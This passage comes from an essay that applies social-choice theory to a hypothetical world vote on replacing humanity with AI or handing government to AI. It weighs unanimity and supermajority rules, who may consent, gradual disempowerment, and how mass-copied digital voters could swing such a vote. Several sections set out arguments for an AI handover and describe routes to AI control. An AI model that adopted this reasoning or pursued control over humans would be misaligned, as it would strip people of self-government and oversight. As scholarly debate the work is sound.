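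Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that an intermediate voting rule is best only if total cost rises on both sides of it. If external cost stays high until the last few votes, as it does in the chapter on rights, and if persuading people gets easier as more of their neighbours agree, an intermediate rule can have the highest total cost. The best choice is then either unanimity or no collective decision. Nguyen places the second option at x = 0, which is a mistake under the original model, where x near zero means that anyone may commit the group. Buchanan and Tullock measure the cost of leaving a matter to individuals separately. Correcting this doesn't change the result, which suggests that a nine-tenths rule for replacement could be a poor compromise, with most of the danger of majority rule and much of the difficulty of reaching unanimity.

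Another way to lower the total is to reduce L. Buchanan and Tullock observe in Chapter 8 that where people can move freely to another jurisdiction, no collective decision can leave them worse off than moving would. A world vote on replacing everyone removes that limit, because there is nowhere else to go. Partial replacement would restore it if dissenters had a community where they could really live. In the first formula, halving L from 40 to 20 lowers the best threshold from unanimity to 79%, so supporters who provided a good exit could reasonably ask for a lower threshold.

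### Where the model fits this vote badly

Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes that people choosing a voting rule don't know which side they will be on in later votes. In the world vote, the proposal is already on the ballot. A woman who longs for grandchildren knows that she would vote no, and one whom Shiller has convinced knows that she would vote yes. As the chapter *Constitutional Uncertainties* notes, people want a high threshold for proposals they oppose and a low one for proposals they favour. A debate about the threshold would therefore repeat the debate about replacement. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups if one group already has a clear advantage. If nine tenths of adults had settled on replacement, they would probably be such a group.

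One could restore the uncertainty by asking each voter to imagine that she does not know her own opinion and has a one in ten chance of being a dissenter. This is a fair test of whether a rule favours one side, but it doesn't produce an agreement, because the 600 million dissenters do know their opinions and haven't consented to the rule.

The model also relies on losses averaging out over many decisions, which fails here for the same reason as in the usual defence of the Kaldor-Hicks test. A dissenter's L therefore has to include everything she would have gained from later votes. A threshold that looks safe for a single vote may also be unsafe over repeated votes, because supporters of irreversible replacement can try again if a proposal fails, but nobody can repeal it if it passes. If each ballot independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty ballots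 would be about 92%.

When losses don't average out, people's attitudes to risk matter more, and those attitudes differ. In *Voting as a lottery*, Attanasi, Corazzini and Passarelli (2017) conclude from a theoretical model that people who are risk-averse or pessimistic about the majority prefer higher thresholds, while people who feel powerful prefer lower ones. An earlier laboratory experiment by Attanasi, Corazzini and colleagues (2014), reported in *Risk aversion, overconfidence and private information as determinants of majority thresholds*, confirmed the link with risk aversion. So there may be no single x that suits everyone, even if nobody knows how she will vote. In a footnote to chapter 7, Buchanan and Tullock concede that sharp differences of this kind could prevent unanimity on the constitution itself.

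Self-interest is less of a problem than it seems. Buchanan and Tullock allow their voter to be "egoist or altruist or any combination thereof", and in an appendix, *Marginal Notes on Reading Political Philosophy*, Buchanan explains that he assumes people act from self-interest but does not recommend that they do. They also suggest that a selfish person and an altruist may choose the same rules at the constitutional stage, since the selfish person could end up in anybody's position.

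That convergence depends on uncertainty about interests, but many people in this debate disagree about morality. Someone who believes that humanity must not give way to machines is just as sure of it when choosing a rule as when voting on a proposal. She counts replacement as a terrible loss even if she would be comfortable herself, so she wants x as high as possible. Someone who cares mainly about the successors counts every year of delay as a loss to them, so he wants x low. Buchanan and Tullock expect disagreements about rules to be mostly about how the rules would work, which people can settle by analysis and discussion. But these two voters could agree about how a rule would work and still never agree on which to adopt.

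### Agreeing in advance that a majority may end you

Everyone could still, formally, adopt a constitution that let nine tenths of them end the lives of the rest. Buchanan and Tullock say that departures from unanimity may themselves win unanimous consent, and they exclude no subject from such an agreement. Four sailors in a lifeboat without food might all agree to draw lots for who will be eaten. Many people would find the agreement horrible, but they can understand why each sailor made it, since all four face the same odds and expect to die without the draw.

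The same kind of reasoning would support a replacement clause only if people were as unsure of their position and as desperate. Today's dissenters don't see themselves as either. Asking them to sign a clause that allows nine tenths to replace them is hardly different from asking them to vote for replacement, and one refusal defeats the clause. They might sign if they thought nobody would use it, but consent given on that assumption would be a poor basis for using it later.

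Buchanan and Tullock hold that a rational person will normally want more than one voting rule, with stricter ones for decisions that could take away her rights. This gives dissenters a good reply if supporters argue instead that people have already agreed by accepting constitutions under which majorities decide most things. If a person accepted majority rule for schools and roads, it would be odd to infer that she accepted it for her own death or for the permanent end of self-government. A constitutional clause would have to mention those things explicitly to cover them.

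Even if everyone signed a plain clause, it would be hard to justify holding the next generation to it, since they did not sign. Buchanan admits that a duty to obey based on contract "runs into immediate difficulty" when the rules apply to people who were not party to it. He prefers the account of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who based the duty on self-interest. A person obeys laws that go against her today because she does better over a lifetime in a society where people obey them. That is a good reason to pay a tax she voted against, but not to accept a law under which others will kill her. After a handover, this reason would hold only if the AI systems treated her well.

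Buchanan and Tullock's theory gives no grounds for calling the clause void if everyone alive has signed it. Others would object that people hold certain rights that no agreement can remove, but Brennan and Buchanan reject natural rights as a source of value outside the individuals who make the agreement. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who believed in natural rights, criticised a manuscript of *The Calculus of Consent* in a 1960 memo, which the Mises Institute's *Rothbard on The Calculus of Consent* discusses. For Buchanan and Tullock, a dissenter's protection comes from not having agreed. That protection is strong while she can refuse the constitution, but it leaves her with nothing to appeal to if she consented to the rule and then changed her mind.

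## Whether replacement should need unanimity when refusal does not

Under a unanimity rule, one dissenter among six billion adults can block the replacement of humanity, even if everyone else supports it. Supporters can fairly ask why the dissenter doesn't need unanimous agreement too. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who made the general complaint in 1965: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!" If continuing humanity also required unanimous consent, it would fall short by 5.4 billion votes in the world vote.

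### The case for treating both answers alike

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made this complaint precise. He listed conditions that a democratic rule for choosing between two options might meet, and proved that only simple majority rule meets them all. The rule must give a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. The result must not depend on who cast which vote (anonymity). The rule must treat the options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too (neutrality, which Goodin and List call symmetry). Extra votes for an option must never hurt it, and when the options are tied, a single voter who changes sides must break the tie.

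A unanimity rule is not neutral, meaning it does not treat the two options alike. If 600 million votes are enough to defeat replacement, a neutral rule would have to let 600 million votes defeat refusal too. Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options alike, and avoid declaring a tie when one side has more votes. Requiring 95% of the vote for either option, and declaring a tie otherwise, would keep the veto and the equal treatment. But people go on living and having children during a tie, so a tie would have the same effect as refusal. Goodin and List suggest that a federation could leave unresolved questions to its smaller units, which here would lead to something like partial replacement.

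Christiano (1990) argues in *Political Equality* that voters are also potential reformers, and that a rule which makes change harder than stability disadvantages anyone who wants to propose a change. Fairness between options can therefore matter to people, even though options have no interests. He is answering the objection that a unanimity rule names no privileged person, and that some people simply happen to like what is already in place. His reply is stronger in the world vote, because everyone already knows which people the rule would help.

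Christiano also retells Barry's example of five people in a train compartment who must either allow smoking or forbid it. A majority vote seems the natural way to decide. If they required unanimity, one passenger who preferred the default could impose it on the other four, whichever option the default was.

The example is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. If one of the five has severe asthma, few people would think the other four could settle the matter by voting. In *A Majority in the Lifeboat*, Waldron discusses a case from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a lifeboat will sink unless one passenger goes overboard. Dworkin thinks the passengers could fairly draw lots but could not fairly vote, because friendships and grudges would determine who drowned. Waldron agrees, but adds that they might reasonably vote on the method, such as whether to draw lots or to pick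 whoever is least likely to survive anyway. A ballot on replacement resembles a vote on a method because it names nobody. But the people who vote no already know that they are the ones who would suffer an unwanted loss, which makes the ballot closer to a vote on who goes overboard.

Equality between voters does not require majority rule either. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Each voter has the same chance of deciding it. In the world vote, the dissenters would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping humanity going, rather than certain defeat under majority rule, though it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to settle the matter that way.

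A different argument for majority rule considers what a voter can expect over many decisions. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a committee member who does not know what proposals will come up. She is disappointed when a motion she supports fails or one she opposes passes. Rae argued that majority rule minimizes such disappointments, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that it is the only rule that does so if future preferences are unknown and members vote independently. In a committee of five whose members are as likely to vote yes as no, each gets her way 22 times in 32 under majority rule and 17 times in 32 under unanimity.

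With six billion independent voters, majority rule raises a person's chance of getting her way by only about five in a million. But real opinions come in large blocs. When 90% of people favor a proposal, majority rule satisfies nine voters in ten and unanimity satisfies one in ten, so assuming independence understates the case for majority rule.

The greater weakness of the Rae-Taylor theorem here is that it treats all disappointments as equal. Rae set aside differences in how strongly people feel, though he remarked in a footnote that a conservative would probably count unwanted change as worse than unwanted stability. In a vote on replacement by killing, the losses would be unequal whatever the voters' temperaments, because dissenters who lost would die, while supporters who lost would go on living in a world they had hoped to leave to better minds.

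Six years later, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae attacked unanimity directly. A community always has some policy in force, even if that policy is to do nothing. So when people disagree, any outcome is against someone's will, and they can't all have a right to refuse. A unanimity rule gives that right to those who like the existing arrangement, however that arrangement came about. In Rae's example, it entitles a man to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when the alternative is to feed someone else's sick child.

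Munger and Vanberg (2021), who follow Buchanan, reply in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* that critics who object to the status quo's privileged position must offer another measure of which changes are legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any measure existed other than agreement. But if agreement is the only measure, the status quo usually fails it too. Munger and Vanberg also mention a softer reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate, but changes without it may be legitimate too. That reading is easier to defend, but under it the 600 million would lose their veto.

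### Whether a "no" does less harm than a "yes"

Goodin and List accept a biased rule if someone can justify the bias. Criminal courts, for example, presume innocence, and most people think they should. A defender of unanimity therefore has to justify favouring this particular status quo, and favouring it so strongly that one voter can preserve it.

The best-known reason for requiring unanimity only for replacement is that people can reconsider a refusal, whereas replacement is permanent. This also partly answers the objection from May's theorem. A rule that treats both options alike in each ballot can still favour replacement if the vote is repeated, because its supporters need to win only once.

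Supporters can reply that waiting also does permanent harm. About 60 million people die every year. If AI rulers would have cured ageing, a ten-year delay would lead to roughly 600 million deaths, as many as there are dissenters in the example. This estimate assumes that the cures depend on handover, but AI systems working under human direction might find them just as fast. A stronger reply is that nobody would really reconsider the proposal under unanimity, because one dissenter in each generation is enough to block it and there will always be one. The permanence of replacement is a good reason to make it slow and difficult, for example by requiring a very large majority in two votes held thirty years apart, but a poor reason to adopt a rule that no proposal could satisfy.

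Another defence is that refusal violates nobody's rights, because a supporter who wants to make way for better minds has no right to demand that his neighbour do the same.

The strongest answer to this is Shiller's argument that people can act wrongly by choosing a worse future, even if they wrong nobody in particular. By refusing replacement, people might forgo billions of excellent lives. A defender of the dissenters can accept this and still deny that the majority may override them, because people are often free to do what they ought not to do. Taxes complicate this reply, since states already use them to force citizens to benefit others. But taxes take money, and a government's right to tax a woman to pay for a hospital does not entitle it to make her donate a kidney to one of the patients. How much further such limits extend depends on which rights hold regardless of the vote.

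The defence also assumes, as Wicksell did, that the status quo is just. If abolishing slavery had required every citizen's consent, slaveholders could have blocked it, and their refusals would have violated many rights. Refusing replacement could likewise violate rights if conscious digital minds already existed as human property. But that would be a reason to free them, which does not require humans to disappear.

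Dissenters can also point out that a supporter who loses the vote can still make way for AI himself, by remaining childless, leaving his wealth to the development of artificial minds, and letting an AI system run his affairs. A dissenter who loses a vote on compulsory replacement has no comparable choice. If all 5.4 billion supporters had no children, they would achieve nine tenths of what they wanted without forcing anybody.

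This works well for replacement by ending births but badly for handover. One person can hand over his own decisions, but not the government of the world. How well it works also depends on what a "no" forbids. If supporters can still build superintelligent successors after a failed vote, dissenters may end up living under those successors anyway. If a failed vote bans building them, supporters can't do what they care about most. Dissenters who want real protection will probably need some restrictions on building successors, and to that extent they do impose their choice on others.

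### The share at which gains exceed losses

One could try to avoid defaults altogether and set the threshold where replacement would do more good than harm. Let p be the share of N voters who support it. Each supporter gains g and each opponent loses l. The total gain is pNg and the total loss is (1 − p)Nl, so the gain is larger when

pg > (1 − p)l, or p > l/(l + g).

In Aidt and Giovannoni's analysis, a voter who does not know which side she will be on chooses the same threshold. The argument here works without that ignorance, but only if one person's gain can be compared with another's loss.

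| Loss to each opponent, as a multiple of g | Required share | Opponents the majority could override |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 billion |
| 9 | 90% | 600 million |
| 99 | 99% | 60 million |
| 999,999 | 99.9999% | 6,000 |

The required share approaches 100% as dissenters' losses grow relative to supporters' gains. A single dissenter's loss would outweigh everyone else's gains only if it were about six billion times as large as each supporter's gain. That is conceivable if supporters gain almost nothing, but most of them expect to gain a good deal.

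Weighted votes give the same answer. Saunders notes that if people's say should be proportionate to what they have at stake, a just democracy may give some people more influence than others. If dissenters stand to lose nine times what supporters stand to gain, and each dissenting vote therefore counts nine times as much, then 600 million dissenters balance 5.4 billion supporters. In practice, though, every voter would have a reason to exaggerate her stake.

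The calculation so far leaves out the successors. Suppose replacement also benefits them by an amount s for each human voter. The condition becomes pg + s > (1 − p)l, and the required share falls to (l − s)/(l + g). With g at 1 and l at 9, the required share is 90% when s is zero, 50% when s is 4, and zero when s is 9. Any larger benefit would make replacement worthwhile in total even if every human voted against it, and a vote would then serve only to find out how much people would mind. No value of l makes this formula require consent, so anyone who thinks a refusal matters in itself, apart from the loss behind it, needs a different kind of argument.

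### One refusal in six billion

Unanimity among six billion people is fragile to a degree that is easy to underestimate. Suppose each voter independently has a one in a billion chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(6 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25%.

If six billion people voted and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, six would refuse on average. For an even chance of unanimity, each voter's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 8.7 billion. Real refusals would cluster in families, religions and countries, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely at any given average rate, but the actual rate would be millions of times higher than one in 8.7 billion.

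If only one person in a billion refused, some of the refusals would be mistakes, such as a misread question or a slip of the hand. Officials could ask each person who refused to confirm her answer. That would catch the mistakes, but it would also identify six people to the six billion waiting for them, and an answer given under that pressure would be poor evidence of what the person wanted. Mistaken yes votes are more dangerous. A dissenter who misunderstands the ballot and votes yes gives up her protection, and nobody has a reason to ask her whether she meant it.

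Other refusals would come from holdouts. Suppose replacement promised a surplus of 60 trillion dollars and everyone would gladly accept an equal share. If 61 people each demanded a trillion dollars for their vote, their demands would exceed the surplus and the proposal would fail. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues more generally that where people can pay one another for votes and bargaining is costly, a measure can fail under a unanimity rule even though all members favour it in principle. Banning such payments would remove the motive for holding out, but it would also remove Wicksell's method of compensating people who really would lose.

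The holdout problem is less relevant to replacement than to roads and taxes. A landowner who demands ten times the value of her field is plainly after the money, but a woman who demands a trillion dollars to let someone kill her may simply not want to die. The problem is most relevant to handover, since many people might care little about their share in government and still see a chance to sell it at a high price.

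A supermajority rule deals with both accidental refusals and holdouts. A threshold that allowed a hundred refusals in six billion would accommodate nearly all the accidental ones in the example, and it would give a lone holdout no bargaining power. It would also override up to a hundred people who meant to refuse. In a footnote to his 1975 essay, Rae suggests that on a strict view of consent, agreement by all but one is no different in kind from majority rule or even dictatorship. That is true for the person who disagrees, but anyone choosing between overriding a hundred people and overriding 600 million would have good reason to care about the difference. The compromise makes sense if the rule is meant to prevent large losses, but not if it is meant to obtain a waiver from everyone whose claims are at stake, since up to a hundred people would not have given one.

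### Giving the veto to groups

A society could give vetoes to groups in proportion to their size, rather than to everyone or no one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea within social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. In the paper's model, each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable to her. The outcome is a list, which may be empty, of all the options society consents to. Someone later makes the final choice from this list.

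Dong and colleagues propose that society should withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or if a clearly better option is available. A fixed threshold, such as acceptance by nine tenths, is enough for the first case. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that assess each option independently of the others, ignore voters' identities, give the same result for options that every voter values equally, and never reject an option because one more person accepts it. But a threshold cannot distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a united minority that ranks an option near the bottom.

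To protect such minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt work by the economist Hervé Moulin. Under their "disapproval veto core", a tenth of the voters, for example, can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than nine tenths of the available options to it. Moulin had shown that any larger veto would sometimes leave no options at all. Dong and colleagues also prove that a rule must exclude at least the options that the disapproval veto core excludes if it identifies the group responsible for each exclusion, protects a united minority in a polarised electorate, and makes a group's block depend only on its own members' votes. The block must also persist if members come to prefer more alternatives to the blocked option or find more alternatives acceptable.

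An option can survive these vetoes with very little support, so they also offer an approval-weighted version, which compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option. A group of s out of n voters, where s is at most half of n, can then veto a share s/(n − s) of the options, and an option passes only if at least half the voters accept it.

In their data, a simple majority threshold sometimes let through an option that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. This happened in 50 of 319 sets of AI-generated answers to ethical questions and in 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a donated kidney. The basic veto core accepted something that most voters rejected in all 60 kidney cases. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems.

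In the world vote, these rules would give the dissenters less protection than they might hope for. On a ballot with only replacement and refusal, they could block replacement under the basic veto core only if they were more than half the voters. Under the approval-weighted version they would need more than a third, which amounts to a two-thirds rule. A longer ballot would help them. If all 600 million ranked the same proposal last and everyone else accepted it, they could block it with at least eleven options under the basic version, or ten under the weighted version. Their protection against being killed would then depend on how many other proposals someone had added to the ballot. That is a strange basis for such protection, though it may be a reasonable way to choose among policies.

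The principle about clearly better options gives dissenters more. If at least one option is acceptable to everybody, Dong and colleagues exclude every option that anybody rejects. Many people who would vote for replacement might also find it acceptable for humanity to carry on. If all 5.4 billion of them did, refusal would be acceptable to everyone, and one dissenter's objection would be enough to rule out replacement. This asymmetry would come from the voters' own opinions, so nobody would need to choose a default. But like any other unanimity, it would end if a single supporter found humanity's survival unacceptable. Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer truthfully, but a supporter who understood the rule would be strongly tempted to call humanity's survival unacceptable even if they could accept it.

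### When the status quo is already changing

All these rules assume that humans remain in charge if the vote fails. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without a vote, a coup or a rebellion by machines. Governments and markets serve human interests partly because they depend on humans as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. They depend on humans less as AI systems become cheaper and better at this work. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, since a firm that insists on human managers could lose its customers to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another until people could no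 longer reverse them.

Legislatures may yet act in time to prove this forecast wrong. But if it is even roughly right, the status quo is a slow handover, and a unanimity rule would protect it. Munger and Vanberg open their paper with a remark by Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, that "the status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." Suppose 90% of adults voted to halt the process. The 10% who wanted it to continue could block the halt, using a veto that was supposed to protect dissenters from replacement.

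Defenders of unanimity can avoid this by applying the rule to a specific outcome instead of to all change. Any step that permanently ended human control would need everyone's agreement, whether or not it came about through a vote, while an ordinary majority could pause or undo the drift. Supporters of handover will object that this baseline assumes the dissenters' conclusion. The best answer is again that a society can lift a pause later. This is a reason to make pausing easier than handing over, but not a reason to let one person decide.

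If replacement required unanimity, it would be hard to say which step toward it the rule applies to. A bank might let software approve its loans, a ministry might let it draft the budget, and a court might let it draft judgments. None of these decisions permanently ends human control by itself. Ordinary life would stop if each one required the consent of six billion people, but if the rule covered only the last step, people might by then have lost the power to enforce their answer.

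## Whose consent counts and when it is valid

A unanimity rule protects only the people whose agreement it requires. If the 5.4 billion supporters in the world vote declared themselves the whole electorate, replacement would pass unanimously. So far the electorate has been the roughly six billion people over eighteen, which excludes about two billion children, everyone not yet born, and any artificial mind that might have a view.

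### The list comes before the vote

A vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because people would first have to know who may take part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Buchanan and Tullock faced a regress in which each voting rule must be chosen under an earlier one, and they stopped it by assuming unanimity at the first stage. That doesn't work here, because anyone left off the first list of voters has no vote and so cannot object. Deciding who belongs on the list requires an argument about who is entitled to a say.

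Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), sets out the main principles for deciding who gets a say. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those subject to the decision's authority, and the affinity principle to those who share national, social or cultural ties. Most elections go by existing citizenship, which is closest to the affinity principle.

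Citizenship is an existing way to decide whose consent counts, and it covers nearly everyone, but it would exclude several million stateless people. States also decide who their citizens are, so one government could change the world's electorate by naturalising ten billion copies of an AI system. If one country voted alone, outsiders would have no say, even if its five million citizens unanimously agreed to build a system that ended up governing everyone else.

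Under the all-subjected principle, whose consent is needed depends on the proposal. Handover subjects everyone alive, and everyone born later, to AI rulers. A compulsory end to births subjects everyone who could have children. But supporters who choose not to have children subject nobody else to their decision, so under this principle they need nobody's permission, even if others object. Brennan and Buchanan's demand that a founding agreement include everyone it will govern is a version of the same idea.

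The all-affected principle is hard to apply because who is affected by a decision can depend on how the vote goes. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), imagines a British referendum on giving 5% of national income to the country's former African colonies. A yes vote would plainly affect people in those countries, but after a no vote their lives would go on as before, and British voters could say the decision never affected them. Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything.

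Including everyone affected might be tolerable in a vote, but not when each person has a veto. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband deeply affects all four, yet nobody thinks they should vote on it, let alone that each could forbid it. If the point of unanimity is to have everyone whose claims are at stake waive them, only those people's consent should be required. This rule is narrower than the all-affected principle, and it depends on a theory of rights, so people who disagree about rights will also disagree about whose consent is required.

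### Children and adults who cannot consent

If a six-year-old says she doesn't want to die, most people would count that as a refusal, but she cannot consent to dying because she doesn't understand what she would be giving up. Parents can consent on their children's behalf to vaccinations, operations and sometimes serious risks, but only for the child's sake. In the rare cases where parents may agree to a child's death, such as ending treatment for a baby in pain that no doctor can relieve, the reason is that more life would be bad for the child. That reason doesn't apply to a healthy child who would be killed to make room for better minds. If children's consent is required, replacement by killing fails even if every adult votes for it.

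Much the same applies to a compulsory end to births. A parent who agreed to it would be giving up freedoms that the child has not yet had a chance to use. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold such rights in trust until the child can exercise them.

Whether a proxy can consent to a handover on a child's behalf is less clear, since parents and parliaments already bind children to constitutions and treaties. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that few people object to denying children the vote, and suggests that leaving humans out of the biggest decisions might be no worse. The comparison overlooks that a ten-year-old will be able to vote in eight years, whereas after a handover she would never have a vote that mattered. A proxy could accept this for her only by judging that good government is worth more to her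 than a share in it, and she might reasonably come to disagree.

Tens of millions of adults have dementia, and others have had profound intellectual disabilities all their lives. Someone who once understood such questions may have left instructions, which a guardian can try to follow. For someone who never could, the guardian can consider only that person's interests. The guardian cannot agree to the person's death, just as a parent cannot agree to a child's, but might sensibly accept a handover of power to AI. Someone who has never been able to vote or manage their own affairs has little political power to lose and might gain excellent care. Including such people therefore blocks replacement by killing, but not necessarily rule by a benevolent AI.

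It is safer to keep two lists, a long one of everyone who has claims and a shorter one of those who can waive them. Anyone who is only on the long list has waived nothing. Listing only those who can consent would avoid these difficulties, but it would let the competent adults unanimously decide to kill everyone else. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes a related problem with Rawls's theory in a footnote. Rawls based full membership of society on two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. He counted children because they have the potential to develop both, but he put off a full discussion of people who never will, which critics have found unsatisfactory.

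### The unborn, the merely possible and the dead

About 130 million babies are born each year, or some 360,000 a day. A unanimous vote would therefore no longer include everyone by the next day, and the agreement would lapse unless it was renewed with each new person. Waiting for today's children to grow up would not help, because by then more than two billion more children would have been born.

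The list of people whose consent is needed can be final only if births stop. If everyone freely chose to have no children for eighteen years, the youngest people would reach adulthood, and for the first time all living humans could answer for themselves, except adults who cannot understand the question. But that electorate could exist only if replacement by ending births were already well under way, even though no one had voted for it.

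People born after a handover could say whether they accept it once they were old enough, but that would be too late to validate a permanent decision made now. Their consent would carry some weight if the arrangement lapsed unless each generation renewed it, but then the handover would not be permanent. A trustee speaking for them in advance faces a different problem, which Shiller discusses in relation to global warming. The result of the vote would affect which people are born, so she can't ask which result would be better for the people she represents. If she asks only whether their lives will be worth living, she will approve almost any outcome in which they live comfortably.

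In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö uses future generations to test the view that democracy adds up people's interests. He concludes that at some point this view must give way to an epistemic one, on which voting is a way of reaching the right answer. Living voters can try to judge what they owe to people in the future, but judging correctly what is good for someone is not the same as having her consent.

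Merely possible people are those who will exist only if the vote goes a particular way. Some humans will be born only if replacement is rejected, and some digital minds will be created only if it passes. Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle seems to include both groups. If all of them had a veto, the possible humans would block replacement and the possible digital minds would block its rejection. If they had ordinary votes, the digital minds would easily outvote the humans. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans.

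The best reason not to require the consent of possible beings is that a person who is never created has no claims to waive. Otherwise, a couple who decided against a third child would be overriding that child's veto. A voter may still vote yes for the sake of minds that could exist, as Shiller would want, but she would be acting on her own view of what is good, not on their authority.

The dead outnumber the living by roughly thirteen to one. They can't consent, and hardly any of them left instructions about artificial minds. A proxy would be agreeing to the loss of what they left behind and the descendants they hoped for, since their own lives have already ended. Edmund Burke saw society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, while Thomas Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson's view is easier to combine with unanimity. If the dead had vetoes,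 a single ancestor who would have been appalled by replacement could block it forever, since nobody could change his mind. Such a veto might well have blocked votes for women too. The living can respect the dead in other ways, such as by keeping their graves and archives, and successors could take over those duties.

### Digital minds and the copying problem

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a future AI system could have both of Rawls's capacities without having any experiences, and that it would then be a full member of society with claims of its own. They do not think any current system is a person. A future system with these capacities could consent for itself, perhaps with a better grasp of the question than most humans. It could also refuse, for instance because it was fond of humans, so adding digital voters under a unanimity rule can only add vetoes.

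Under any lower threshold, the number of voters matters, and digital minds can be copied. Suppose that only 10% of the six billion human voters favour replacement, and that someone creates D billion digital minds who all vote yes. The proposal reaches a required share t when

(0.6 + D)/(6 + D) ≥ t, or D ≥ (6t − 0.6)/(1 − t).

| Required share | Digital yes votes needed | Doublings, starting from one mind |
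|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 billion | 33 |
| 90% | 48 billion | 36 |
| 99% | 534 billion | 39 |
| 100% | No number is enough | None is enough |

At any threshold short of unanimity, whoever decides who can vote can decide the outcome. Raising the threshold from half to 99% requires fewer than seven more doublings of the number of digital minds voting in favor. If they doubled every day, that would delay the result by less than a week. In practice, a shortage of computer chips would slow this down a great deal, but anyone with enough money could buy more chips without the dissenters' consent.

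Unanimity avoids this only while humans are in charge. Once AI rule is the status quo, the same rule would let one digital mind veto a return to human government.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the potential number of digital minds supports handover. If digital minds have interests that matter morally, the argument goes, a liberal society should give them economic and political rights, as it has done for groups it used to exclude. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Humans would then have handed over control without abandoning any liberal principle, and could keep it only by disenfranchising most of the population. Bradley and Saad (2025) give this argument some support in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, a working computer model of a human brain with roughly the mind of an ordinary adult. She is subject to laws and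 economic arrangements in which she has no say, and they think this plausibly wrongs her.

The developer of an AI voter can choose what it wants. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises a similar worry about companies, which the law treats as persons for some purposes. If companies could vote, the people running them would have several votes each. An AI developer would be in an even stronger position, because a company has to form its subsidiaries one at a time. Parents also create voters and try to shape their opinions, but children take eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents.

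In Emma's case, the developer deletes her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. Bradley and Saad hold that any later agreement of hers that rests on this kind of brainwashing is morally objectionable. Her vote would be suspect for the same reason. Discounting it would be cruel to Emma, because she would lose her say over something someone else had done to her.

Bentham's Bulldog recognises the danger of power grabs and proposes that an international project build the AIs, or that regulators require them to be virtuous. This would stop a company from creating a majority for its own ends. But officials would then be choosing voters based on the voters' values, which no liberal state may do with its human citizens. Officials who know in advance how the new voters will think have in effect decided the vote.

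Votes could also be counted differently. A mind that copied itself could have to share one vote among all the copies. This works for an hour or so, while the copies are still alike, but after ten years apart they may have different jobs, friends and opinions. They may also merge again. "One person, one vote" requires knowing how many persons there are, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this question has a clear answer for such a system. They also ask whether humans and artificial persons should live under separate constitutions. A proposal would then have to pass among humans and among digital minds separately, and copying in one group would not affect the result in the other. This would protect humans as a group, but not a dissenter outvoted by other humans.

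*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts more weight on rights that require others to leave digital people alone, such as rights to hold property and make contracts. It also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. This compromise would have spared Emma a good deal, but she would still have no say in the laws she lived under. The liberal argument is strong for minds that already exist, but it doesn't oblige anyone to create billions of them. People who want to treat digital minds as equals and also keep governing themselves therefore have good reason to decide how many to make before making any.

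### Competence and information

Even if a voter is among those whose consent is needed, her yes vote does not release anyone from a duty unless she is competent to make the decision, knows what she is agreeing to, and has not been manipulated into it. She must also have acceptable alternatives, which matters most when others infer her consent from her staying.

Elections do not test voters' competence, for good reasons. A voter who misunderstands a tax proposal does little harm, because millions of other votes dilute her mistake. Tests also invite abuse, and officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that it would be insulting to make people prove their mental capacities before treating them as equals. But other votes don't dilute a mistaken waiver. If a woman ticks the box for replacement by killing because she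 thinks she is approving a new pension scheme, she has not given anyone permission to kill her. Doctors check that a patient understands an operation before they accept her signature, and they should check more carefully when the operation is more dangerous. A world vote that also served as six billion waivers would have to be as open as an election and still check each voter's understanding as carefully as a hospital does.

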